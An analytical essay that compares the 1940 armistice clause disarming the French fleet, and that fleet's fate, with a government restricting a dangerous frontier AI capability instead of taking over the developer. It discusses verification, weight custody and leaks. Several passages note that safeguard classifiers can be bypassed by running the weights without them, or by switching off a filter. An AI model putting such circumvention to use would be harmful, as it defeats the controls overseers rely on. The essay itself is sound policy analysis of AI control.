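# Restricting a frontier AI capability without taking over the developer: the French Navy clause of 1940 as a model, and how compliance would be verified

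## The French Navy clause of 1940 and the question it poses for AI

Article 8 of the armistice that France signed with Germany on 22 June 1940 required France to bring most of its warships into port and disarm them under German or Italian supervision, but the ships stayed French. Germany had just defeated France in six weeks, yet it neither took the fleet nor asked to own it after the war.

Governments may now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. A few companies train the most capable AI models, and some of these models can do things a government may think too dangerous to leave unrestricted, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. The government could take over the company, or it could remove only the dangerous ability and leave the company its models, staff and business, which is roughly what Germany did with the French Navy. The comparison concerns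 the structure of the arrangement and implies no moral likeness between Nazi Germany and a government that restricts an AI company, or between France and the company.

### What France had to do, and what Germany promised

The official German text, printed in *Dokumente über den Waffenstillstand mit Frankreich* (1940), required France to assemble its fleet in ports to be named later, with each ship's peacetime station guiding the choice. There the French had to demobilise and disarm the ships under German or Italian *Kontrolle*, a word that has caused much argument. Ships released to the French government to protect its interests in the colonial empire were exempt. All other warships abroad had to return to France.

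In exchange, Germany declared that it did not intend to use the ships in ports under German control for its own war purposes, except those it needed for coastal guard and minesweeping. It also declared, "solemnly and expressly", that it did not intend to claim the fleet when peace came. Both declarations state only an intention, which is weaker than an undertaking.

The article does not define disarming, which leaves open whether guns had to come off, where the ammunition should go and how many sailors could stay aboard. The American translation reproduced in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice* (1940) also renders the same pair of German verbs in two ways: "demobilize and lay up" for the fleet, and "demobilized and disarmed" in Article 4, which covers the armed forces as a whole.

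Other articles covered enforcement. Article 10 required France to stop ships from going to England or anywhere else abroad. Article 22 set up a German armistice commission, which took its orders from the German High Command, to regulate and supervise how the terms were carried out. A French delegation could present French wishes to the commission and receive its instructions. Article 24 let Germany end the armistice at any moment if France failed to meet its obligations, and the treaty provided no neutral party to decide whether France had failed. Italy's separate armistice, signed two days later, had a nearly identical naval article with the same promise about the peace. It also required France to demilitarise the naval bases at Toulon, Bizerte, Ajaccio and Oran within fifteen days.

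### Two disputes over the wording

London worked at first from a different version of the German promise, in which Germany declared that it "will have claims to make respecting the French Fleet" at the final peace negotiations. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* gave Washington the substance of what the British ambassador in France had telegraphed to London.

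The published text means the opposite. The German reads *nicht beabsichtigt*, "does not intend", and the American translation, which WW2DB credits to the US Government Printing Office, agrees. For the authoritative text, the American diplomatic papers refer readers of Kennedy's telegram to document no. 523 in *Documents on German Foreign Policy*, series D, volume IX. Böhme's *Deutschland und Frankreich im Zweiten Weltkrieg* (1966) cites the German edition of the same document and summarizes that Germany renounced any claim to the fleet, both during the armistice and in the future peace treaty. Kennedy's version is therefore wrong. Someone probably dropped a "not" between Bordeaux and London, though the telegram does not show where.

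The error mattered because senior people repeated it. Churchill (1940) told the House of Commons on 25 June that the terms "explicitly provide for further German claims". A New York dispatch in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive, dates the release of the terms in Berlin to the same day, so Churchill may well not have seen the official text. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Welles)* records that Welles confronted the French ambassador in Washington with the supposed clause. The ambassador threw up his hands and said he had never known of the clause, which did not exist.

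The argument over *Kontrolle* is harder to settle. Military History Online's *Mers-el-Kebir* gives the popular account, in which the British misread the French word *contrôle*, meaning inspection, as the English "control", meaning command of the ships. That account wrongly describes the armistice as a French draft. The catalogue entry for Bundesarchiv's *Deutsch-französischer Waffenstillstandsvertrag vom 22. Juni 1940, Compiegne* (1940) gives the location of a German original, and the title of a French archive item listed by EHRI, *807 traduction française du texte allemand de la convention d'Armistice franco-allemande*, indicates that it is a translation from German.

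The point about meaning still holds, however, because the German word is used much like the French one. The best evidence is Article 5, which allowed Germany to demand the *Auslieferung*, or handing over, of French weapons, but also to forgo this for warplanes if the French disarmed them and secured them under German *Kontrolle*. Böhme reports that this exception was a late concession to the French negotiators. In that article, *Kontrolle* is the alternative to possession. Article 12 similarly has German and Italian *Kontrollen* watching over airfields in the unoccupied zone, where the word most naturally means inspection teams. "Supervision" is the better translation, and some English-language readers had it within weeks. The Auckland Star's *Wrongly Stated* (1940), published on 9 July, described the fleet as disarmed "under supervision".

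What "control" meant in practice still depended on the port. Article 8 also refers to ports "under German control", and Brest, on the Atlantic coast, lay inside the zone that German troops were to occupy. A ship with its peacetime station there would have had to disarm in a port held by German soldiers. French officials later spoke of disarmament in "non-occupied ports", but the Auckland Star noted that this phrase does not appear in the terms Germany published.

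Translation also explains less of the British alarm than the popular account suggests, because most of Churchill's objections hold against the correct text. The ships would reach the designated ports fully armed and disarm only afterwards. Germany could stretch the exception for coastal guard to cover almost any vessel, and could cancel the armistice on a pretext. Above all, Churchill saw no value in Germany's solemn assurances, and invited the House to ask half a dozen countries what they were worth. Eight days after his speech, British forces opened fire on the French ships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing 1,297 French servicemen, as Varley (2024) recounts in *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir*.

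### Why Germany asked for so little

Italy wanted much more. Mussolini met Hitler in Munich on 18 June, the day after Marshal Philippe Pétain's new French government announced that it was seeking terms. Böhme relates that Mussolini came to demand territory in France and Africa and the delivery of the French fleet to the Axis, and that Hitler talked him out of the naval demand. Böhme was chief of staff of the German Armistice Commission from 1940 to 1943 and later wrote its history for a research institute in Munich, so he had first-hand knowledge of the arrangement but also had his own part in it to defend.

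His explanation is that Hitler wanted Britain to come to terms and thought this most likely if France dropped out of the war. Hitler therefore had to keep the colonial empire, and the French ships and aircraft that could still fight, from joining the British. The terms had to be acceptable to Pétain, and the promise about the fleet was meant to remove any temptation to sail the ships to Britain or America.

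Other accounts of Munich agree on this point. In *Sowing the Seeds*, Varley (2023) cites the diary of Galeazzo Ciano, the Italian foreign minister, which records Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, saying that Germany did not want to push the French too hard in case they handed the fleet to Britain. *When Churchill bombed France* attributes the same fear to Hitler, and adds that the German navy and Mussolini had both pressed for taking the ships. The accounts conflict on how Hitler responded to the occupation plans. *Hitler and Mussolini meet in Munich* (2009) has him refusing the Italian request to occupy the Rhône valley, while Böhme writes that he raised no objection.

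Two days after the Munich meeting, Hitler met the head of the German navy. The record, *Conference of the Commander in Chief, Navy, with the Führer* (1940), covers France briefly. Hitler "wishes to refrain from taking any measures which would affect French honor", and the fleet is "therefore" to be interned at Brest and Toulon. Some units were to remain available to defend Indo-China, and Germany would ask for minesweepers and harbour vessels during the negotiations. These terms include most of what became Article 8, and the only reason given for them is French honour.

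Historians often add a further motive, the fear that a French government would leave for North Africa and carry on the war from the empire. This seems plausible, but the evidence is mainly an Italian diary and later reconstruction, whereas concern for the ships is well attested. Varley writes that General Charles de Gaulle's radio appeal from London on 18 June raised this fear, citing Ciano's diary and a later historian. Böhme mentions the empire, but as something that might join the British along with the fleet. The preamble that General Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the German High Command, read to the French delegation listed preventing a renewal of the fighting as the first aim of the terms, which fits the theory but does not prove it. The naval record of 20 June contains nothing about a government in exile.

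Such a fear was well founded, whatever Hitler thought. The governments of Poland, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium had gone abroad to continue the war, and Paul Reynaud, Pétain's predecessor, had wanted to do the same from the French colonies. In a June broadcast quoted in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, the senior French official in Tunis spoke of an empire of 60 million men. According to Böhme, the new government had told its negotiators to refuse any demand to surrender the fleet or allow the occupation of any part of the empire. Its foreign minister had already assured the American diplomat Biddle that the fleet would never go to the enemy (*The Deputy Ambassador in France (Biddle) to the Secretary of State*). General Charles Huntziger, who led the French delegation, feared harsh Italian terms and told the Germans that France would sooner resume fighting than accept them, with its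 navy and air force still intact.

French commanders privately rated this option poorly because, according to Böhme, they believed that they could not hold North Africa and that Britain would soon have to give up as well. But Germany could not be certain how France would choose, and the ships could sail while the politicians argued. A milder demand reduced the risk, and Germany gave up little by making it. Once the terms arrived, the French government judged them "hard, but in nothing offensive to French honour". This judgment is on record because the Germans were listening to the delegation's telephone line.

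### The AI terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable models. A model is a mathematical function that takes in text, computer code or images and produces a response. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are typically many billions of numbers. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Further training rewards useful answers and completed tasks.

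The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Most customers never receive the file, but send requests over the internet to machines that the developer owns or rents, and get back only the answers. Custody, meaning physical or technical control of the weights, can therefore be separate from legal ownership. For example, a thief has custody of a stolen copy but no right to it.

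A capability is something a model can do when asked in the right way. The restricted capability is the one a government order forbids, such as finding and exploiting software flaws beyond a stated level. Capabilities are not stored separately in the model's file. A model that is good at finding software flaws for programmers to repair, for example, has learned much of what an attacker needs.

A safeguard is a measure that stops users from reaching a capability. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or limit who may use it. The developer can also add a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests or answers. A classifier does not change the main model, so anyone who runs the model's weights without the classifier has the full capability.

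Disarming a ship or a model means making it unable to do a specified harmful thing while its owner keeps it. Seizure means taking ownership, possession or command of the ship or model, or of the organisation that holds it. Disarming can be shallow or deep. A useful measure of its depth is restoration time, which is how long the owner, or someone who takes the ship or model, would need to make the lost capability usable again. For a warship, this depends on crew, fuel, ammunition and the state of the guns. For a model, it may be a few minutes to switch off a filter, or as long as it takes to retrain the skill.

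In the comparison, the government that issues the order stands where Germany stood, and the developer's management stands where the French government stood. The other correspondences are these:

| France in 1940 | AI counterpart | Part in the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet | The model, held as weights | The asset that its owner keeps in disarmed form |
| The crews | The developer's technical staff | People who can run the asset and could restore its lost capability |
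| The colonial empire | The developer's outside options, such as moving abroad or publishing the weights | What the owner might do if the terms are too harsh |
| The armistice commission | The inspector, a state agency or an independent evaluator | The body that checks compliance |
| Britain | Rival states | Outsiders who could suffer if the disarming fails |

Britain had no seat on the armistice commission and no inspectors in the ports. Its ministers had to judge the disarmament from the text of the terms, which they first received in a faulty version, and from the assurances of two governments, one of which they did not believe. If a government restricted one of its own AI developers, a rival state would also have no part in the inspection unless the order provided for one.

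## What became of the French fleet, 1940 to 1943

Germany never obtained a working French battleship or cruiser, mainly because French crews at Toulon sank their ships in November 1942 as German troops came to take them. By then Britain had attacked part of the fleet at Mers-el-Kébir and disarmed another part by agreement at Alexandria. These events are evidence of whether Article 8 worked for the governments that signed it and for Britain, which did not trust it.

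### Mers-el-Kébir, 3 July 1940

When the armistice took effect on 25 June 1940, most of the fleet lay outside Germany's reach. *The French Collapse*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, places only a few units at Toulon, with six cruisers at Algiers and a squadron that had been serving with the British at Alexandria in Egypt. Two new battleships, the Richelieu and the unfinished Jean Bart, had escaped from the Atlantic coast to French Africa. The strongest group, under Admiral Marcel Gensoul at Mers-el-Kébir, had the modern battlecruisers Dunkerque and Strasbourg, two older battleships, a seaplane carrier and six destroyers. Article 8 of the armistice required these ships to go home to disarm.

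France had made Britain many promises about its ships. Admiral François Darlan, the head of the French Navy, had promised that none would fall intact into enemy hands. On 24 June Gensoul gave a visiting British admiral his word of honour that Frenchmen would fight his ships or nobody would. Many British naval officers believed these promises, and the British government did not quite call them false. Varley notes that the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, told the French that it trusted Darlan's good faith but feared he could not resist a German or Italian seizure. According to a telegram from Kennedy, the British government called the French government "apparently helpless" in instructions to its ambassador in France, and ruled out any reliance on German promises. Washington had similar doubts. Welles asked the French ambassador whether Germany's assurance about the fleet was worth any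 more than its assurance about Czechoslovakia after the Munich agreement.

The British therefore estimated how much time they would have if the promises failed. The Chief of Naval Staff, Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, advised that Germany could make efficient use of captured capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in about two months, and Italy in about three. *The French Collapse* adds in a footnote that many naval officers thought these figures too low, because the French were very unlikely to hand over a ship intact and still less likely to help the enemy run it. The National Interest's *When Winston Churchill Bombed France* suggests that the German navy may have lacked the men to crew the ships. But the War Cabinet assumed that Germany would get the ships if it wanted them, whatever the French intended. On 27 June it decided to stop the ships from returning to France, by force if necessary.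 Pound had warned three days earlier that the operation would not be worth the likely British losses.

Vice-Admiral Sir James Somerville took a British force to Mers-el-Kébir, and a letter in his name reached Gensoul shortly after 9.30 on the morning of 3 July. It offered three courses:

- sail with the British and go on fighting Germany and Italy;
- sail with reduced crews to a British port, from which Britain would send the men home;
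- sail with reduced crews to a French port in the West Indies, where the ships would either disarm to Britain's satisfaction or perhaps pass into American care until the end of the war.

Under either of the first two options, Britain would return the ships after the war or pay for any damage. If Gensoul refused all three, he had six hours to sink his ships, or Somerville would use force.

The letter did not offer disarmament at Mers-el-Kébir, the course closest to Article 8. An earlier version of Somerville's orders had included immediate disarmament, but the final version put the West Indies first. Varley reports that the Cabinet opposed offering disarmament on the spot, though it would accept the idea if the French proposed it. Somerville could then agree only if the work was completed within six hours under his supervision and kept the ships out of service for at least a year, even if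 they reached a fully equipped dockyard. The letter did not mention these conditions, so Gensoul could hardly have proposed measures to meet them. *The French Collapse* judges that the conditions in effect ruled out anything short of scuttling (sinking one's own ship). A year was six times as long as Pound thought Germany would need to bring a captured ship into use.

The talks went badly from the start. Somerville's envoy, Captain Cedric Holland, spoke fluent French and knew Gensoul, but Gensoul was angry at the British fleet waiting offshore and refused to see him until 4.15 p.m. At 9.45 a.m. Gensoul had reported to his superiors that he faced an ultimatum to sink his ships within six hours, leaving out every alternative the British had offered. Darlan was away, and his chief of staff ordered all French naval forces in the western Mediterranean to prepare for battle and join Gensoul. The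 British intercepted the order, and London told Somerville to settle matters quickly. Shortly after one o'clock British aircraft had mined the harbour entrance, which made it harder for Gensoul to accept any proposal that required him to sail. According to Varley, his only concession was an offer to start releasing reservists the next morning.

The British opened fire shortly before six. The battleship Bretagne blew up, killing 977 men, three-quarters of the 1,297 French dead. British shells, and an air attack three days later, put the Dunkerque out of action for about a year. The Strasbourg, one of the two ships that Britain most wanted to destroy, escaped undamaged to Toulon. The attack had been meant to keep it out of French home ports.

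London decided on the attack without knowing of two developments. On 24 June Darlan had sent his fleet a last order that the ships were to stay French, with reduced French crews. If the armistice commission tried to prevent this, the crews were to sail for the United States or scuttle their ships without waiting for further instructions. The British did not know of this order before 3 July. On 30 June Italy had agreed that some ships could disarm at Toulon or in African ports. The French Admiralty sent this news to London by two routes, but only a garbled version arrived.

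*The French Collapse* leaves open what difference this information would have made, but it probably would have made little. An Italian commission would still have observed any ships that disarmed in African ports. Darlan's order was stronger than his earlier assurances because it did not depend on his remaining free to act, but London could not know whether every captain would obey it.

The letter itself contained a more promising option. Both Darlan's order and the third British offer accepted American ports or American care as a refuge, but Gensoul did not mention the offer in his report to his superiors. A similar arrangement worked at Martinique, where, according to Global Maritime History, the aircraft carrier Béarn and two cruisers stayed, neutralised under American guarantees. Britain could accept that arrangement because it relied on a government Britain trusted and a place Germany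 could not easily reach.

### Alexandria, July 1940 to 1943

The squadron at Alexandria consisted of the battleship Lorraine, four cruisers and three destroyers. Its commander, Admiral René-Émile Godfroy, was a friend of Admiral Sir Andrew Cunningham, who commanded the British Mediterranean Fleet from the same harbour. On 27 June Godfroy offered to pump the fuel out of his ships, so that the British would not need to keep a large force in port to watch them. In return he wanted an assurance that they would not seize the ships, which the Admiralty refused to give. Godfroy still promised not to try to leave, and said that if Darlan ordered him out he would first ask to be released from his promise.

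Two days later the Admiralty asked Cunningham about seizing the squadron on the day of the operation at Mers-el-Kébir. Cunningham strongly opposed this. He replied that the ships were in no danger of falling into enemy hands and that their crews would scuttle them at their moorings if attacked. That would block the harbour and antagonise the French officials who helped run the Suez Canal, he said.

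On 3 July, on London's orders, Cunningham gave Godfroy a choice between putting his ships out of seagoing condition, with skeleton crews paid by Britain, and sinking them at sea. Godfroy answered that he would have to sink them. Cunningham suspected that Godfroy objected mainly to sending men away, so he wrote privately to ask only that he discharge his fuel and put his torpedo warheads ashore. Godfroy agreed at once, although the French Admiralty had just ordered him to leave harbour, by force if necessary. By 5.30 that afternoon his ships were pumping out oil.

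The Admiralty nearly undid the agreement the same evening by ordering Cunningham to start removing French sailors, "especially key ratings", before dark. The sun had already set at Alexandria when it sent the signal, and Cunningham ignored it. Meanwhile, Godfroy learned of the attack at Mers-el-Kébir and stopped the pumping. At seven the next morning he withdrew all his undertakings, and the British could see his ships raising steam and preparing their guns.

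The French needed six to eight hours to raise steam, and Cunningham used that time to bypass their admiral and appeal directly to the crews. British ships flashed a message in French offering generous terms, and boats carried it round the squadron on large blackboards. British captains went aboard to reason with the French captains, whom most of them already knew because each French ship had a British host ship in port. The Admiralty suggested taking the British fleet to sea and fighting from there, but Cunningham refused to hurry. Early in the afternoon the French captains gathered on Godfroy's flagship. An hour later Godfroy asked to see Cunningham, declared that he yielded to overwhelming force, and agreed to keep discharging fuel and to make his ships unable to fight.

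The question of the crews took longer to settle. The title of EHRI's archive entry, *texte de l'accord Godefroy-Cunningham passé à Alexandrie le 7 juillet 1940*, dates the agreement to 7 July. Under the terms printed that week in the Hokitika Guardian (1940), the ships kept enough oil for use in harbour, and parts of their armament went ashore in the care of French authorities. Only the men needed for care and maintenance stayed aboard, while the others left for Syria and later France. Britain guaranteed the remaining men pay, supplies and a return to France after the war.

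The Alexandria agreement left the ships in French hands, but Britain, which doubted the disarmament, could watch it every day, as it could not at Mers-el-Kébir. Britain could also accept a lower standard at Alexandria, because Germany could not reach the ships and they could not refuel in secret. The agreement does not seem to have required that the ships be kept out of service for a year.

Trust between the two admirals and the threat of British force both helped bring about the agreement. A British official statement printed under the heading *Demilitarised* gave as a reason that Godfroy was in a foreign harbour facing "a greatly superior British Fleet". The agreement also depended on Cunningham's willingness to resist or ignore his own government's instructions.

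The agreement lasted almost three years. The French kept skeleton crews aboard under close British guard, and Godfroy still served in a navy that answered to Pétain's government, now at Vichy. In July 1942, a member of the British Parliament asked what orders Godfroy had lately received from Pierre Laval, the head of that government, and the minister for the navy replied that the agreement provided for the "immobilisation" of the ships (Hansard, 1942). The squadron joined the Allies in 1943, after the rest of the fleet had sunk at Toulon.

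### Supervision after July 1940

Within two days of the attack at Mers-el-Kébir, the German armistice commission offered not to enforce the disarmament of the French fleet, citing the attack as its reason. The offer had substance, although the London dispatch in the Evening Post's *Disarming of Fleet* (1940) dismissed it as an empty gesture because Germany did not possess the fleet. Upward (2016), in *Ordinary Sailors*, a history of the French Navy under Vichy, writes that the terms of Article 8 grew milder after Mers-el-Kébir and again after Dakar, the West African port where French forces resisted a British and Free French attack in September 1940. A French fleet that would fight the British was useful to Germany, so the attack at Mers-el-Kébir weakened the case for disarming the remaining ships even as it damaged some powerful ones.

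On 25 September 1940 the French formed a new active fleet at Toulon, the Forces de haute mer or High Seas Force, by agreement with the German and Italian commissions. Article 8 had prescribed disarmament, but in practice the commissions set a strict limit on how many ships could be in commission or in training. The French had to place the rest, except ships overseas or on local defence duty, in reserve under a status called *gardiennage d'armistice*, or armistice custody. Ships moved in and out of reserve for refits, and a fuel shortage generally limited the force to one major outing a month. *Toulon, 27 novembre 1942. Le sabordage de la Flotte* (Lecoq, 2022) reports that by November 1942 the High Seas Force had 38 ships and another 135 vessels lay in the port.

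Germany knew a good deal about the French ships' condition. Lecoq, drawing on the historian Hannsjörk Kowark, describes daily German military intelligence reports from January to November 1942 on each ship's berth, equipment, crew and weapons, so Germany was not relying on the commission's inspections alone. According to one popular account, French crews falsified their fuel reports and tampered with the gauges to save enough oil to reach North Africa. If this is true, the French hid the quantity that mattered most for an escape. The evidence for it is thin, but the German naval command did not assume the tanks were empty. In November 1942, after more than two years of supervision, it estimated that the fleet could leave port in four to six hours.

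The German commission at Wiesbaden also conveyed German demands. By 9 July 1940 it had told the French that the German navy had seized 24 minesweepers at Rochefort, on the Atlantic coast. According to Upward, Germany requisitioned 77 French vessels in the first two years. The exception in Article 8 covered minesweepers, but it is unclear whether it covered all 77 vessels.

The occupied zone contained 12 of France's 15 shipyards, and Germany treated the 20 warships under construction there as spoils of war. It also threatened yards with reprisals if they refused to build warships for Germany, which the armistice prohibited. In May 1941 the French agreed to let Germany use the naval base at Bizerte, in Tunisia, to supply its army in Africa. When a French admiral asked the commission for batteries and periscopes for French submarines, a German officer replied that France could have "anything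 we are not using".

Upward also describes a disagreement about how far the French navy cooperated. Claude Huan, a historian of the navy, points out that the yards launched only 30,000 of a planned 250,000 tons in two years, and regards the delays as bureaucratic resistance. Upward is less convinced and quotes a September 1940 directive in which Darlan told dockyard heads that resisting German demands was futile. On either view, Germany left the main warships alone until November 1942 but used the minesweepers, yards and bases around them.

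### Toulon, 27 November 1942

Allied forces landed in French North Africa on 8 November 1942, and Darlan, who was in Algiers, changed sides. Hitler argued that the landings and the ceasefire that followed had made the armistice void. German troops occupied southern France on 11 November but stopped outside Toulon. According to Lecoq, the ships were still safe for the moment because Hitler knew that for several days he would have no military means of stopping them from leaving.

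The French admirals did not use those days. On 12 November Admiral Jean de Laborde, who commanded the High Seas Force, asked his captains to promise to take no action against Germany or Italy and to defend Toulon against the Allies. One captain refused and lost his command. The next day Darlan appealed to the fleet to sail to Dakar, and Laborde contemptuously refused. Some sailors on the flagship Strasbourg and the cruiser Colbert demonstrated in favour of leaving. Germany, meanwhile, got the French to withdraw their army units from the area by 14 November and their naval air units by 21 November. On 18 November Hitler ordered the seizure of the fleet.

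German tanks and infantry entered the port at 4:30 a.m. on 27 November. They captured the admiral in charge of the port, but his staff warned Laborde. The troops then got lost in the dockyard and reached the quays only at about six. By then Laborde had ordered his crews to scuttle their ships. They followed instructions that the navy had settled in December 1940 and repeated many times since, in line with Darlan's order of June 1940. Twelve Frenchmen died and 26 were wounded.

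The losses below are Lecoq's. Other counts differ by a few ships.

| Class | French crews sank | German forces took |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 3 | 2 obsolete hulks |
| Cruisers | 7 | None |
| Destroyers and torpedo boats | 29 | 3, already disarmed |
| Submarines | 12 | 4, badly damaged |
| Smaller and auxiliary vessels | Fewer than 40 | 39, most of them sabotaged |

Lecoq counts nearly 90 ships, totalling 235,000 tons. Canuel (2015), in *An Ambiguous Partnership*, uses a 1944 French naval report that puts the tonnage at 248,800, about a third of the fleet's 1939 total. Five submarines left the harbour. Three reached Algiers and Oran, Spain interned one, and the crew of the fifth sank it after clearing the harbour channel.

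The larger ships that Germany captured were therefore already disarmed by the French, or too old or badly damaged to fight. But Germany did not capture most of the disarmed ships. The High Seas Force had only 38 ships, so more than half of those that sank must have come from the port's other vessels, many of which were in reserve or under repair. The French sank even ships that could not move. German boarders defused the demolition charges on the cruiser Jean de Vienne, in dry dock, but the French had opened the valves and the ship flooded. On another cruiser, the Dupleix, boarders closed the valves, but the captain had the charges lit.

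The ships that escaped capture had men aboard with clear instructions and enough warning to carry them out. The three captured destroyers probably had too few men aboard to do the same, though the number is uncertain.

At Alexandria, the Admiralty wanted the key sailors ashore at once, because a ship without them would take longer to bring back into service. But at Toulon, sailors kept the ships from Germany. Removing the crew makes a disarmed ship harder for its owner to rearm, but also easier for someone else to seize. A government that restricts an AI developer would face a similar problem with the technical staff, because the developer also needs them to protect the model weights from theft.

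### Where historians disagree

Darlan wrote to Churchill in December 1942 that the navy had done at Toulon what he had promised in 1940. The claim is partly fair, since the crews carried out his order to scuttle more than two years after he gave it. But it does not follow that Britain should have relied on his word in July 1940. The scuttling narrowly succeeded, helped by a warning that got through and by German troops who got lost.

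Germany also had less need of the ships by then. Lecoq writes that Hitler had lost faith in large surface warships after the British sank the Bismarck in 1941, and that the German naval command wanted above all to deny the French fleet to the Allies. *The French Collapse* cites a German record of Hitler's meeting with Mussolini in June 1940, in which Hitler said that scuttling would be a good solution. The scuttling at Toulon therefore gave Germany much of what it had wanted from Article 8. It is weaker evidence of whether the French could have held out if Germany had badly wanted to use the ships itself.

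Historians also differ on why Britain attacked at Mers-el-Kébir. Varley accepts that the danger was real and that Britain could not stake its security on verbal promises, but questions how it used force. He thinks Britain wanted to show the world, and above all the United States, that it would stop at nothing. Martin Thomas and Richard Toye, whom Varley cites, go further and call the attack a symbolic or even rhetorical act. Philippe Lasterle, who studied whether Gensoul could have prevented the bloodshed, concludes that Churchill forced the decision, according to a bibliography hosted by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies. The National Interest instead defends Churchill and criticizes the naval officers for being ready to accept Darlan's promises without considering that Germany might blackmail France into cooperating.

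Inspectors in the ports whom Britain trusted might have prevented the attack if Britain acted mainly from fear that Germany would get the ships, but they might not have if it acted mainly to show resolve. The evidence supports both motives. Alexandria shows that Britain would accept disarmed ships with French crews when it could watch them, but the secret one-year standard suggests that by 2 July the Cabinet was not looking hard for such an arrangement at Mers-el-Kébir.

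The disagreement about Toulon is mostly among French writers. Charles de Gaulle called the scuttling a pitiful and sterile suicide in his memoirs, and Lecoq largely agrees, arguing that the fleet could have sailed to join the Allies while Germany could not stop it. Vaisset and Vial (2020), in *Success or failure?*, argue that it was more than a failure, given what scuttling means in naval tradition, and note that the Allies at first saw it as a humiliation for Germany. Varley writes that the navy defied the Vichy government's instructions, whereas Lecoq treats the scuttling as Vichy's own decision. The standing orders of December 1940 support Lecoq's view, because the navy had prepared to scuttle the fleet for almost two years while serving that government.

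## Choosing between restricting a capability and taking over the developer

A government that thinks a frontier model is too dangerous to leave alone must first decide how much to demand. It can order the developer to remove one capability, or it can take command of the weights, the staff or the whole company. There are many steps between the two. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely American path in which the government first requires reports and tests, then makes some releases conditional on its permission, then directs part of the company's work and computing power. This third stage already gives the government considerable control over a company it does not own. Nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these stages don't satisfy the government or a crisis intervenes.

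### The 1940 reasoning as an argument

Hitler's reasons for asking so little apply to any asset that its owner can still move or destroy. An owner who is about to lose the asset anyway has little reason to cooperate, and may resist, flee with it or destroy it. Letting the owner keep it in a restricted form gives them something to lose by fleeing. A limited demand can therefore secure more on average than an attempted seizure, although a successful seizure would secure more.

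An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose full control of a model is worth 100 to the government, and reliable removal of the dangerous capability is worth 70. If either attempt fails, someone the government cannot control ends up with the capability, an outcome worth −100. A takeover that succeeds with probability *p* then has an expected value of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*). A restriction that holds with probability *q* has an expected value of 70*q* − 100(1 − *q*).

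| Illustrative case | Takeover succeeds | Restriction holds | Value of takeover | Value of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can escape, and inspectors can check the restriction | 60% | 85% | 20 | 44.5 |
| The owner cannot escape | 95% | 95% | 90 | 61.5 |
| The owner can escape, and can also evade the restriction | 60% | 60% | 20 | 2 |

Restriction is the better choice only in the first case, and even there a takeover would be better if its chance of success rose above about 72%. The argument for a limited demand therefore holds only if the owner has a real means of escape and someone can check compliance with the restriction.

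Restriction also requires a government that mainly wants to deny the capability to others. If the government wanted to use the capability itself, removing it might be worth only 10, and the value of restriction in the first case would fall to −6.5. Germany mostly wanted to deny the French fleet to Britain, so Hitler could tolerate the ships being sunk. A government worried about a hacking model would likewise lose little if the developer deleted the weights, but a great deal if they reached another country or the open internet.

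Model weights are easier to move than warships and harder to watch, because someone can copy a file and leave the original in place. The government could take over a company and find every model where it should be, even though someone had taken a copy the night before. This could also happen under a restriction, but the prospect of a takeover gives people more reason to make the copy.

The owner must also believe that the demand will stop there. Germany promised not to use the main French warships, then spent two years requisitioning smaller vessels and pressing for the use of yards and bases. In *Locked Down*, an essay on American AI policy, Leicht expects controls to accumulate in a similar way, with officials overreaching after each scare and then partly retreating, but usually leaving some of the new control in place. A developer that expects this has less reason to accept the first order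 quietly.

### Does a developer have anything like France's empire?

France could threaten to carry on the war from its colonies with its navy intact. An AI developer could make several similar threats, but most of them are weaker.

**Moving abroad.** The company could move its weights abroad in hours, but it would leave behind most of what it needs, including its data centres, electricity contracts and many of its customers. It would also have to obtain advanced chips, whose export the United States also controls. Leicht argues that developers rely on centralised infrastructure, volatile investment and the government's goodwill, and will accept a great deal of control to stay competitive. The government in turn depends on them to keep its strategic lead and support the stock market. This mutual dependence gives a developer some bargaining power as long as it stays in the country.

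The threat of staff leaving is more serious. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal authority over the company but could not run it without its staff. A government that took over a developer could face the same problem, particularly if the staff objected to military work. Staff have much less reason to leave under a restriction, because they keep their employer, their pay and most of their research. The comparison has limits, since Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and a government could press other companies not to make such an offer.

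An American developer could challenge a restriction in court, though its case may be weak. France had no such option in 1940, since Germany alone decided whether France had broken the armistice. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. It draws on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about export licences for encryption software, in which a district court treated software as protected speech. By the paper's account, the Ninth Circuit declined on appeal to extend this to object code, which instructs a machine rather than addressing a human reader. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

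Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme with proper procedures. They see administrative law as a greater threat to such a scheme, because courts may require Congress to grant the licensing power explicitly. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk and favour constraining dangerous AI, so this last point runs against their own preference. Their analysis suggests that a developer has a better chance of defeating an order based on an old statute than one based on a new law written for the purpose. A lawsuit can also delay an order, which may matter to the government almost as much as the verdict.

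**Publishing the weights.** A developer could make its model impossible to restrict by putting the weights on the internet. Like the scuttling at Toulon, this would be irreversible, but it would give everyone the asset instead of destroying it. Management could hardly make the threat credible, because the company would be giving away its main product and inviting prosecution. An angry employee or a thief is a more plausible source of a leak, and a takeover may anger employees.

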